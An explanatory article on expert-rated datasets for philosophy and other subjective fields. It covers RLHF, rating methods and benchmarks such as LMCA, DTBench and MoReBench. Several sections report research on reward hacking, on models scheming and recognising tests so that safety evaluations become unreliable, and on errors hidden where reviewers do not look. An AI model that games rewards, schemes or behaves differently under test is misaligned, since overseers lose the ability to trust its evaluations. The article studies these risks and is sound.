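# Expert judgement datasets for philosophy and other subjective domains

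## Why some judgements have to be collected from experts

An annotated dataset is a collection of items, such as texts, photographs or medical scans, each with a judgement that a person has made about it. The judgement may be a score, a choice between two options or a written comment. Adding these judgements is called annotation, and the people who do it are called raters. Any careful adult can be a rater for many datasets, because almost anyone can make the judgements required, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Other items need an expert rater, someone with recognised training or research experience in the field, such as a radiologist for a scan or a philosopher for an argument about free will.

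AI developers use annotated data for training and evaluation. In training, they adjust a model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to what the raters approved. In evaluation, they leave the parameters unchanged and compare the model's outputs with the raters' judgements to measure how well it does the task. Developers hold some items back from training for evaluation, because a model trained on the answers may reproduce them without being able to do the task.

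### Preferences and automatic checks

Preference data are the most common way to bring human judgement into training. Raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer collects many such choices. Nobody can rate every output that a model produces during training, so the developer uses the choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score, r. The usual fitting rule sets the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 per cent. Fitting adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher reward, using the reward model's score as the reward.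 This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model only approximates the raters' choices, which themselves only approximate quality. With enough training, a language model can therefore drift towards responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a pass or a fail. This "verifiable reward" rests on ground truth, an answer that is correct independently of raters' opinions, and it costs so little per attempt that a model can practise on an enormous scale. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) notes that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer,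 made rapid progress on tasks of this type. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same group at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that models are typically worse where nobody can verify the result by experiment or proof.

### Questions without an answer key

Many questions have answers that can't be checked by a program or a laboratory experiment. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer or a widely accepted method of finding one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) is true. Whether a compound causes cancer is not a conceptual question,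 however long the studies take, because scientists broadly agree on what would settle it. Whether a fast method exists for breaking large numbers into their prime factors is not conceptual either, because a proof would settle it.

Many subjects combine conceptual questions with questions whose answers can be checked. In voting theory, what makes a rule fair is a conceptual question, but a mathematical proof can show whether a given list of fairness conditions is contradictory.

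Whether a question needs expert judgement depends on how an answer can be checked, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar boundary in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Forecasts of the distant future do count, because the outcome will be known too late to help anyone who has to judge the forecast now.

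Philosophy is especially hard to annotate. A biopsy can often show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, but no later event will show whether an opinion about free will is right. Philosophers also disagree about method, for example about how much an intuition on a particular case should count against a simple general theory. Few people can judge the work, because a fluent argument may fail on a distinction that an untrained reader will not notice.

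Expert judgement still has some value. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating conceptual work "pretty weak", but observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws on the same observation to propose that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they share the conclusions. The proposal also relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good, though few could match it. Carlsmith is less hopeful, partly because philosophers still disagree to some extent about quality.

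Some parts of philosophy come close to having an answer key. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, identifies decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology as the most promising fields for AI, because a system can formalise a published theory and then search for counterexamples. Test scores are consistent with this. Cooper and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 per cent of 407 questions on a multiple-choice test of decision-theoretic reasoning. On LMCA, their dataset of expert-rated critiques of philosophical and related positions, the best models in August 2026 still scored well below the maximum that noisy human ratings allow. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests differ in format as well as subject. As of October 2026, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

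### Taste, contested expertise and slow checking

People use the word "subjective" for several different situations, and a dataset that suits one of them can be useless in another.

In matters of taste, one reader can prefer plain prose and another ornate prose without either being mistaken. The developer needs to record how preferences vary among the people who will use the model, which takes many raters from that population. A literature professor's preferences count no more than another reader's. Averaging everyone's answers would discard the variation.

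Two philosophers can read the same critique of utilitarianism and disagree about whether it succeeds. Each thinks the other has missed something, and often one of them has. Polling a thousand members of the public would not help to show whether this has happened. Better data would come from a few qualified people who rate the same critique and write down their reasons, so that later users can distinguish an oversight from a standing dispute.

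Some work is difficult to check but still has a correct answer. A long proof, for example, is either valid or invalid, regardless of what a mathematician thinks after studying it for an hour. In such cases, expert opinion is a temporary substitute for a verified answer, and money is better spent on the time, tools and follow-up studies that eventually produce one.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Spotting a bus in a picture is fuzzy by this definition, because it is hard to specify exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, yet people do it reliably. They worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous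 aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If someone had collected expert ratings on the aether in 1880, the raters would probably have agreed closely and been wrong. Physicists could correct the error through experiments, but a conceptual field may have nothing comparable.

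### What the data would be for

People ask language models for advice on moral and political questions, and a model that cannot distinguish a good argument from a merely fluent one will advise them badly. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, includes AI for philosophy among the applications that could help humanity through a dangerous period, on the grounds that help with moral reflection might prevent "subtle but catastrophic moral errors". The writer Bentham's Bulldog personally estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if such systems fell short, they would probably come closer than humans.

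The other use is research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Many researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI, and they would then have to judge the results. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators mainly check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, and people have a good record at this. In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue about it.

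Much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. For instance, researchers have shown that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways, and others can repeat and extend the experiment. But some of the research is conceptual, such as describing how a future system might become dangerous or criticising a safety method that nobody can test yet. Deciding whether a mass of evidence shows that a system is safe is also partly conceptual. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI could take over the empirical work first and then help people evaluate the conceptual work.

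Bowkis and colleagues are more worried. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps researchers to estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely measure this by putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how strongly each result bears on whether the system is scheming, and then combine the results into one estimate. Suppose that ten tests all come out well, but all ten depend on the model being unable to recognise a test. If the model can recognise one, all ten results are unreliable, and an estimate that treated them as independent will be far too confident. In most sciences later work would expose such a mistake, but here developers might deploy a misaligned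 system before anyone found it.

Yet the same paper gives a reason to doubt that expert annotation is the remedy. When human judgement is systematically flawed, a model trained on it learns to satisfy the flawed judge, and its remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not enough for these tasks. The alternatives they see are training on easier tasks, in the hope that the skill carries over, and scalable oversight, which means improving the human's judgement, for example by splitting a task into parts that are easier to check. Ratings of short philosophical arguments could plausibly contribute to either, as the easier task or as a test of an oversight method, but they could not serve as the answer key for a safety assessment.

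Much of the argument for such datasets is about timing. Cooper and colleagues argue that whether people deal with AI risks in time depends heavily on how early AI can do the risk-reducing work relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could reverse the order in which the two arrive, and recommends curated datasets as one way to achieve it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that a good dataset is likely to stay useful for longer than software tailored to one model.

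### Whether judgement can improve on its own

All this assumes that a developer can improve a model's philosophical judgement ahead of its other abilities. That judgement may simply improve with general capability. When Cooper and colleagues ranked models on LMCA in 2025, the order largely followed the models' general standing, with newer and larger versions typically ahead of older and smaller ones. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default. He thinks getting it earlier might matter, but he worries more about whether such systems will be disposed to use it well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks general intelligence may or may not be enough. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced philosophers as a by-product, which suggests that it may be. But careful reasoning might make a system's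 beliefs consistent without correcting its mistaken starting points.

Other results suggest that conceptual reasoning is at least partly independent of other abilities. In the 2025 tests, switching on step-by-step reasoning made little difference. On a measure of ranking error where random guessing scores 0.173, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, with margins of error of around 0.02. Cooper and colleagues guessed that reasoning skills trained on mathematics and code did not carry over to conceptual questions. The 2025 result may already be out of date, because in a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 with written-out reasoning and 0.065 without it. In the August 2026 scores, Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini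 3.6 Flash were not their companies' best models at conceptual reasoning, although they led their companies' models on many outside benchmarks.

The most direct evidence that a small expert dataset can make a model better at judging critiques comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 340 expert-rated critiques, which closed about half the gap between it and Opus 4.8 on critiques it had not seen. However, most of the gain came from giving weak critiques lower ratings, many of them machine-written, and a model that judges arguments better does not necessarily produce better ones. Cooper and colleagues also report that conceptual reasoning scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate, with models nearing the best attainable score, around August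 2027. If general progress continues at that rate, a targeted dataset may put a model only months ahead.

*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that the agenda will fail to deliver its promised improvement, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps today's somewhat misaligned systems from scheming. The agenda's advocates accept that better conceptual reasoning could lead AI systems to scheme sooner, and they consider this a more serious risk than speeding up AI in general. But they expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh it.

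## What the expert is asked to judge

Anyone using expert data to improve a model's philosophical judgement first has to choose a task for the experts. A philosopher who knows the free will debate could say whether humans have free will, grade an essay on the question, pick the better of two essays, or list what any good essay should cover. The philosopher could also write questions about the debate that have right answers, or check the logical links between answers. These tasks produce different data, which support different conclusions about a model.

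| Task | What the expert receives | What the expert produces |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A question or statement | An answer or a degree of agreement |
| Single-text rating | One text | A score or a category |
| Pairwise comparison | Two texts on the same problem | A choice of the better one |
| Rubric | A problem, before any model has answered it | A weighted list of criteria |
| Question with a right answer | A topic, or a draft question to check | A question with its answer key |
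| Consistency check | A draft logical rule that links several questions | Approval or rejection of the rule |

### Verdicts on the question itself

The most direct approach is to ask experts what they think. Henne and colleagues asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with statements about the philosophy of science, from 0 per cent ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100 per cent ("This strikes me as exactly right"). The philosophers also chose the positions they preferred, such as scientific realism (roughly, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is) or instrumentalism (which treats theories as tools for prediction). *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) turned the survey into a test by having a language model impersonate each of the 535 respondents and comparing its views with theirs.

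A comparison like this shows how well a model can reproduce the spread of opinion in a profession. It reveals little about reasoning, because a model can learn which camp holds which view without being able to defend any of those views. A developer also cannot mark a model wrong for siding with a minority of philosophers, since the minority may be right. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar confusion in ethics, where researchers often measure whether a model shares common human values and present the result as evidence that it can apply a moral principle to a case.

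Verdicts are also impossible to check, beyond making sure that respondents understood the question and answered sincerely. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA around arguments so that nobody would have to verify the conclusions.

### Rating a single text

Early work on argument quality used members of the public and very short texts. IBM had built Project Debater, a system that debated people live, and its researchers wanted software that could separate good arguments from bad ones. *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) presents 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics, collected mostly from crowd workers. Each argument is one or two sentences long (35 to 210 characters). Ten crowd workers judged each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion of the topic.

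The researchers chose a yes-or-no question because they expected each rater to use a numerical scale differently. They measured each rater's reliability by how well that person usually agreed with others. An argument's score was the total reliability of the raters who said yes, divided by the total reliability of all ten. An argument that racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor scored 1, while one that merely agreed with an unnamed previous speaker scored 0.09.

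Raters hardly agreed about quality. Their average kappa was 0.12, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.83, on the simpler question of whether each argument was for or against the proposal. When the researchers randomly split the ten answers into two sets of five and computed a score from each, the two scores correlated at only 0.42. The dataset was useful for ranking short contributions to public debates, but a line that works in a speech may be a poor argument, and 210 characters are too few for an objection and a reply.

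*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer texts and better-qualified readers. Its dataset, LePhilBench, uses the opinion of the Court and the dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three annotators with legal training and formal training in jurisprudence, the philosophy of law, answered fourteen questions about each of the 220 opinions, producing 9,240 labels. The questions, which a professor of US constitutional law helped to design, include whether the opinion interprets law by its text or its purpose, and whether the judge applies rules strictly or considers practical consequences. For each question, the annotator chose one of two opposed tendencies or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Each annotator needed more than an hour per case, so the researchers left the other 379 cases they had collected without human labels.

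These annotators described the opinions rather than graded them. A reader can recognise that a judge relies on the text of a statute without thinking that judges should. Even so, two annotators gave the same label only 69 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.474. Agreement was about 81 per cent on the easiest question and 51 per cent on whether an opinion favoured formal equality (treating everyone the same) or substantive equality (correcting for disadvantage). Zheng and colleagues considered the labels partly subjective and kept all three. But when the annotators disagreed on a plainer matter, whether an opinion answered yes or no to the legal question in its case, the professor decided.

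The best models agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and they answered "hard to say" more often where the annotators had split. In a second test, models labelled a judge's past opinions, and the researchers combined the labels into a profile. Other runs of the models then predicted the judge's answer in a new case from the profile, without the judge's name. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent without a profile. This is some evidence that the fourteen questions capture something real about how judges decide. The results don't show whether a model can tell a well-argued opinion from a bad one, because nobody asked the annotators to make that distinction. Quality scores, like those that experts gave to critiques in LMCA, test this directly, but they require all the raters to mean the same thing by each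 point on the scale.

### Choosing between two texts

Raters don't need a scale if they only have to say which of two texts is better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested how well such choices track good reasoning. The researchers were working on a US intelligence programme meant to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports.

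Teams first worked on 17 problems with known solutions, including syllogisms, probability puzzles and working out where someone took a photograph. They wrote 279 explanations of their answers, averaging 162 words. Raters then saw two explanations of the same problem and chose the better justified one, without knowing how large each team was or how accurate its answer had been. Because the problems had known solutions, the researchers could count how often a rater chose the explanation that came with the more accurate answer.

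The novices were 218 crowd workers. The experts were five postdoctoral researchers and an advanced doctoral student. All six had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had marked logic coursework. Neither group received training for the task.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the explanation with the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Agreed with another rater about the same pair | 70.6% | 81.0% |

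Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy in both rows. The difference in accuracy in the table is slightly too large, because the experts rated only nine problems, which the researchers had picked partly to suit the experts' knowledge. In a separate analysis of those nine problems, with the same number of ratings from each group, the experts were right 76 per cent of the time and the novices 66 per cent. That ten-point advantage is useful, though perhaps smaller than a developer paying experts would hope for.

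The experts did worst on a probability puzzle. Two groups have 100 people each, and 20 per cent of Group A and 60 per cent of Group B have a flying licence. Teams were told that a person drawn at random from the two groups has no licence, and had to work out how likely the person is to belong to Group A. Eighty people in Group A and 40 in Group B have no licence, so the answer is 80/120, or 67 per cent. One team quoted Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, but applied it to people who do have a licence and got 25 per cent. Only 7 per cent of the teams' answers were correct, and the experts chose the more accurate explanation 44 per cent of the time. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the shortage of correct answers made it harder to tell good explanations from bad. If they are right, this is a worry for philosophy, where most arguments on an open question could be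 wrong in ways that nobody has noticed.

Comparing every pair also takes much more work as the collection grows, because n texts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 texts and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by relying on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. They arranged the texts in an AVL tree, a data structure that keeps items in order and rebalances itself as it grows. A rater compares each new text with one near the middle of the ranking, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on until only one place remains. Each new text needs roughly log₂ n comparisons, so 100 texts need about 664 comparisons, or 1,993 ratings if three people make each one. For 1,000 texts, the total is 29,897 ratings.

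The shortcut works only if several people make each comparison, since one bad early choice can put a text in the wrong half of the ranking. With two experts per comparison, the tree's ranking had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all their comparisons, compared with 0.47 with one expert. The experts' choices were transitive in about 90 per cent of triplets and the novices' in 74 per cent.

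Even a perfectly reliable choice contains little information. It doesn't show whether the winning text was excellent or merely less bad, and a rater who finds one essay more original and the other more careful can only record an overall preference. The Melbourne result, which comes from problems with solutions, also shows that people can often recognise the reasoning behind a correct answer. That makes it plausible that philosophers can recognise good philosophy, but nobody could run the same check in philosophy.

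### Writing a list of criteria

With a rubric, experts do most of their work before any model has answered. They read a problem and list what a good response should contain, and a grader then checks a response against each criterion separately. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made as a kindness. In others, an AI agent has to decide what to do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

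About two-thirds of the 53 experts had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each meant to cover a single aspect of the reasoning, and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could then edit the list or add to it, and the research team reviewed the result. The dataset has 23,018 criteria. In effect, a response's score is the share of the total weight that it earns, and it earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault described.

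Unlike an overall score, a rubric can show where a model is weak. The models Chiu and colleagues tested met roughly four-fifths of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing moral considerations against each other.

The dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so a rubric should reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test whether the rubrics did this, Chiu and colleagues asked one group of experts to write weak, middling and strong reasoning for an assigned conclusion to each of 30 dilemmas. Scores under the rubrics differed significantly between the three levels. A second group wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusion, and the two sets of strong texts averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two experts who independently decided whether responses met the criteria agreed fairly well, with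 a kappa of 0.75. The researchers used a model judge for the main results because each model required thousands of these decisions.

Long responses have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also uses rubrics, has the same problem. Chiu and colleagues therefore calculate a second score by multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing it by the model's average response length in characters, so a model that averages 2,000 characters keeps half its score. When they graded written-out reasoning, the smallest model came first in three of the five model families on the first score, but the largest came first in four of the five on the second. It's hard to draw conclusions about moral reasoning from a ranking that depends so much on how the scoring treats length.

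Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, raise the more basic objection that many of the criteria are too narrow. The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, and not to tie them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the dataset against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with a second model reviewing the changes. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 tested models from 70.9 to 89.3.

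When Zhu and Lazar paired expert-written criteria with model-written ones that made nearly the same point, the experts' versions were often narrower because they had extra conditions, such as requiring a response to identify a consideration and also explain how it affected the conclusion. Responses met the experts' criteria 81.4 per cent of the time and the models' criteria 89.4 per cent.

But the higher scores do not show that the models reason well, because looser criteria are easier to meet, and language models decided which criteria to loosen. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, within three points of the best model tested. The test may therefore have lost the details that separated good answers from adequate ones. The experts were also told to make each criterion specific to its dilemma, which is hard to combine with a rule that most good responses should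 satisfy it.

Zhu and Lazar show convincingly that the original scores are hard to interpret. No human philosophers answered the same dilemmas under the same conditions as the models, so nobody knows whether a score of 60 or 70 is poor. They also point out that a list of criteria can't test whether the final recommendation follows from the considerations before it. A response can mention every relevant point and still draw the wrong conclusion from those points.

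### Writing questions that have right answers

Experts can sometimes avoid rating by finding the parts of a subject where answers are provable. DTBench, from Cooper's group at Redwood Research, does this for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. The questions are about situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do.

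The best-known situation of this type is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either $1 million or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Philosophers have argued for decades about what to do, but some questions about the problem have definite answers. Evidential decision theory, for example, recommends the act that would give you the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and even philosophers who reject the theory accept that it does.

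In DTBench, 407 questions have objectively correct answers, and a second expert checked every one. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box, and don't count towards the score because they have no right answers. Separating the two lets developers measure whether a model understands decision theory without rewarding it for agreeing with Oesterheld.

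Random guessing scores 40 per cent, so a model that scores 70 per cent is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Claude Fable 5's score is nearly perfect, which leaves the best models almost no room to improve. This is an impressive result on the settled part of the subject, but it is weak evidence of how well models handle the rest, where a philosopher has to decide which theory to accept or notice that all the existing theories are wrong.

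Kierans and colleagues tried to build a test with right answers in ethics, where fewer claims can be proved. They used a language model to extract arguments from three articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reference work by academic philosophers. The model restated each argument as explicit premises and a conclusion. Experts reviewed the arguments and kept about two-thirds. They rejected those that misrepresented the source, had premises that did not support the conclusion, or had a conclusion that followed trivially. In the test, a model must work out the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion.

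The right answer here is what a text argues, so a philosopher can check it without deciding whether the argument succeeds. The review could remove bad extractions but not add arguments the extracting model had missed. Only one annotator built the final set, and the model judge that compares answers with it agreed only moderately with that annotator's grading (kappa 0.52).

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model omits correct claims or adds wrong ones. Much of the shortfall came from the format. Some models split a conclusion of the form "X and Y are wrong" into two correct halves, and the judge gave them no credit for either. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score on the questions that asked for premises from 0.51 to 0.66. Kierans and colleagues also removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions that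 asked for a conclusion, and most scores fell only slightly or improved. The models probably already knew these famous arguments, so a high score may show recall of moral philosophy more than an ability to follow an unfamiliar argument.

### Checking for consistency

Logic limits which combinations of answers can be right, even when nobody knows the answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60 per cent to the claim that humans have free will, and 70 per cent to the claim that humans have free will and every event has a prior cause. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable, and the model has made a mistake whether or not humans have free will.

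Cooper and colleagues' ACCoRD applies this idea to conceptual questions. It asks separate instances of a model for probabilities or preference rankings, then checks whether the answers obey a constraint. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the group's published index. The reviewer has to decide whether the constraint follows logically from the exact wording of the questions, but doesn't need an opinion about the questions themselves. This makes ACCoRD much easier to expand than a set of expert ratings.

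A consistency check mainly helps to identify models that developers should not trust. If a model contradicts itself about a set of questions, its reasoning about them is unreliable. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, because a model that answered 50 per cent to everything would satisfy the free will constraint above, and a person can hold a consistent set of absurd beliefs. The check also ignores reasons, so two models that give the same numbers get the same score even if one has an excellent argument and the other has none.

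### What narrower tasks leave out

Experts generally agree more when the task is narrower. IBM's study gives the clearest comparison because it collected two kinds of judgement on the same arguments, with a kappa of 0.12 for quality and 0.83 for which side they took. In MoReBench, experts who only had to say whether a response met a criterion reached 0.75. Narrow tasks are attractive to developers because consistent labels are easier to learn from and require fewer raters.

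Some of the disagreement has only moved to an earlier stage, though, when the criteria are written. Two philosophers may agree that a response mentions a patient's autonomy but disagree about how much autonomy matters in that case. In MoReBench, one expert decided how much it matters by choosing a weight, and another reviewed it. The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement about whether responses met the finished criteria, not whether a different pair of experts would have written the same criteria. DTBench's answer key likewise depends on which questions Oesterheld chose to include.

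Narrow tasks can also miss the qualities that philosophers value most. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper describing two cases in which a person has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge. It overturned a definition of knowledge that many philosophers had taken for granted. An expert's 1962 rubric for essays on knowledge would probably have rewarded a clear account of justification, truth and belief, and Gettier's paper would have earned few points. A consistency check would not have singled it out, and nobody could have written a multiple-choice question with Gettier's answer as the key before he thought of it. But a good philosopher who read the paper and gave it an overall rating could have seen why it mattered.

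An overall rating allows for a surprise of this kind, but raters disagree more. LMCA compromises by asking raters how good a single critique of a position is, without requiring them to decide whether the position is true or giving them a list of points the critique should make.

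## How one philosophy dataset was built

The design of LMCA depends on the premise that people can judge an argument in its context more reliably than they can judge a conclusion. To decide whether utilitarianism is true, for example, a philosopher would have to weigh two centuries of arguments, compare the theory with its rivals and allow for objections that nobody has thought of yet. People who have spent their careers on this question still disagree. Judging how much one objection damages one argument is much easier. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism on the grounds that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, and a critic replies that many people want to know the truth about their lives even when it will make them miserable. A committed utilitarian can admit that this is a serious problem for the argument, because the theory might still be true for some other reason.

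The same reply would be irrelevant to a different argument, such as the argument that utilitarianism is the only theory that counts everyone's interests equally. A rater who saw the reply on its own could not score it sensibly. Each item in LMCA therefore pairs a position with a critique that tries to refute it as fully as possible. Positions range from a single line to an essay of many pages.

The premise doesn't always hold. Sometimes a position depends entirely on a contested claim, such as that God exists, and the critique argues against that claim. The rater then can't score the critique without taking a view on the claim. Other critiques are "intuition pumps", examples meant to provoke a particular reaction, and whether one works often depends on what the reader already believes. The team found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations of a text. But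 four of the six raters were members of the team at Redwood Research, and raters with less in common might have disagreed about conclusions more often.

### Collecting positions and critiques

The team took positions from books, coursework and blogs, and used language models to write others. They adapted 18 from DebateBench, a collection of competitive debate transcripts, and six from VivesDebate, a set of debates in Catalan about whether surrogacy should be legal. A few items came from the US law school admission test, where some questions require candidates to find the statement that would refute a short argument. One position is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld, who is also one of the raters.

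The subjects vary widely. One position is that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. Another is that poverty does not make people less free, and a third is that the state should force every residential district to match the country's ethnic mix. This variety helps test whether a model can judge arguments in general. But the team was mainly interested in AI safety and decision theory, and only a small minority of the items were about either when they first offered the data to other researchers.

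Language models also wrote many of the critiques. Models can produce far more critiques than experts have time to rate, so the team scored the candidates with their best model judges and picked ones on which the judges disagreed. An expert's rating will probably add little when every judge gives a critique 0.1, but when one judge gives it 0.8 and another 0.2, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the expert's rating shows which.

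*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out a side effect of this method. A bad critique was more likely to enter the dataset if it fooled one of the judges than if none of them liked it, so the weak model-written critiques lean towards the kind that judges overrate. In one set of held-out critiques, the Qwen model, before its training, gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29 per cent of the very weak model-written critiques and 10 per cent of the very weak human-written ones. Some of this difference may come from how the team chose the critiques, rather than from a bias towards machine-written prose. The researchers think the effect is fairly small, because nobody selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

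### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater judges | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | Without those claims, the position collapses |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true | It contains no false claims |
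| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort | The meaning is reasonably precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | All of it is filler |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | It makes one point only |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

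A higher score does not always mean a better critique. An ideal critique has a dead-weight score of 0. The single-issue score describes only the critique's structure, so a critique that makes two excellent but independent objections gets a single-issue score of 0.

The team define a critique's centrality and strength by how much the critique should lower a reader's confidence. The rater imagines a reader who is at first fully convinced by the position. A critique with centrality c and strength s should lower this reader's confidence from 1 to 1 − cs. For example, if both are 0.5, the reader should end up 75 per cent confident.

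Sometimes a rater can calculate centrality. Suppose a position's author says that X has a 50 per cent chance of being true, that Y independently has the same chance, and that either would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75 per cent. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

A critique can be strong without being central. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critic describes an agent that remembers a great deal and is harmless. This is a good answer to the claim that memory always makes an agent dangerous, so the strength could be fairly high. But the position is only that such agents are potentially dangerous, so the centrality is very low.

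The two scores are also meant to stop critics from gaining or losing credit by adding bad objections. Suppose X accounts for half of a position and Y for the other half. A critic who attacks only X and refutes it gets a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 1. A critic who also makes a failed attack on Y gets a centrality of 1, because the critique targets the whole position, and a strength of 0.5, because only half of the attack succeeds. Centrality multiplied by strength is 0.5 in both cases. The failed attack on Y still counts against the critique in other scores, such as correctness.

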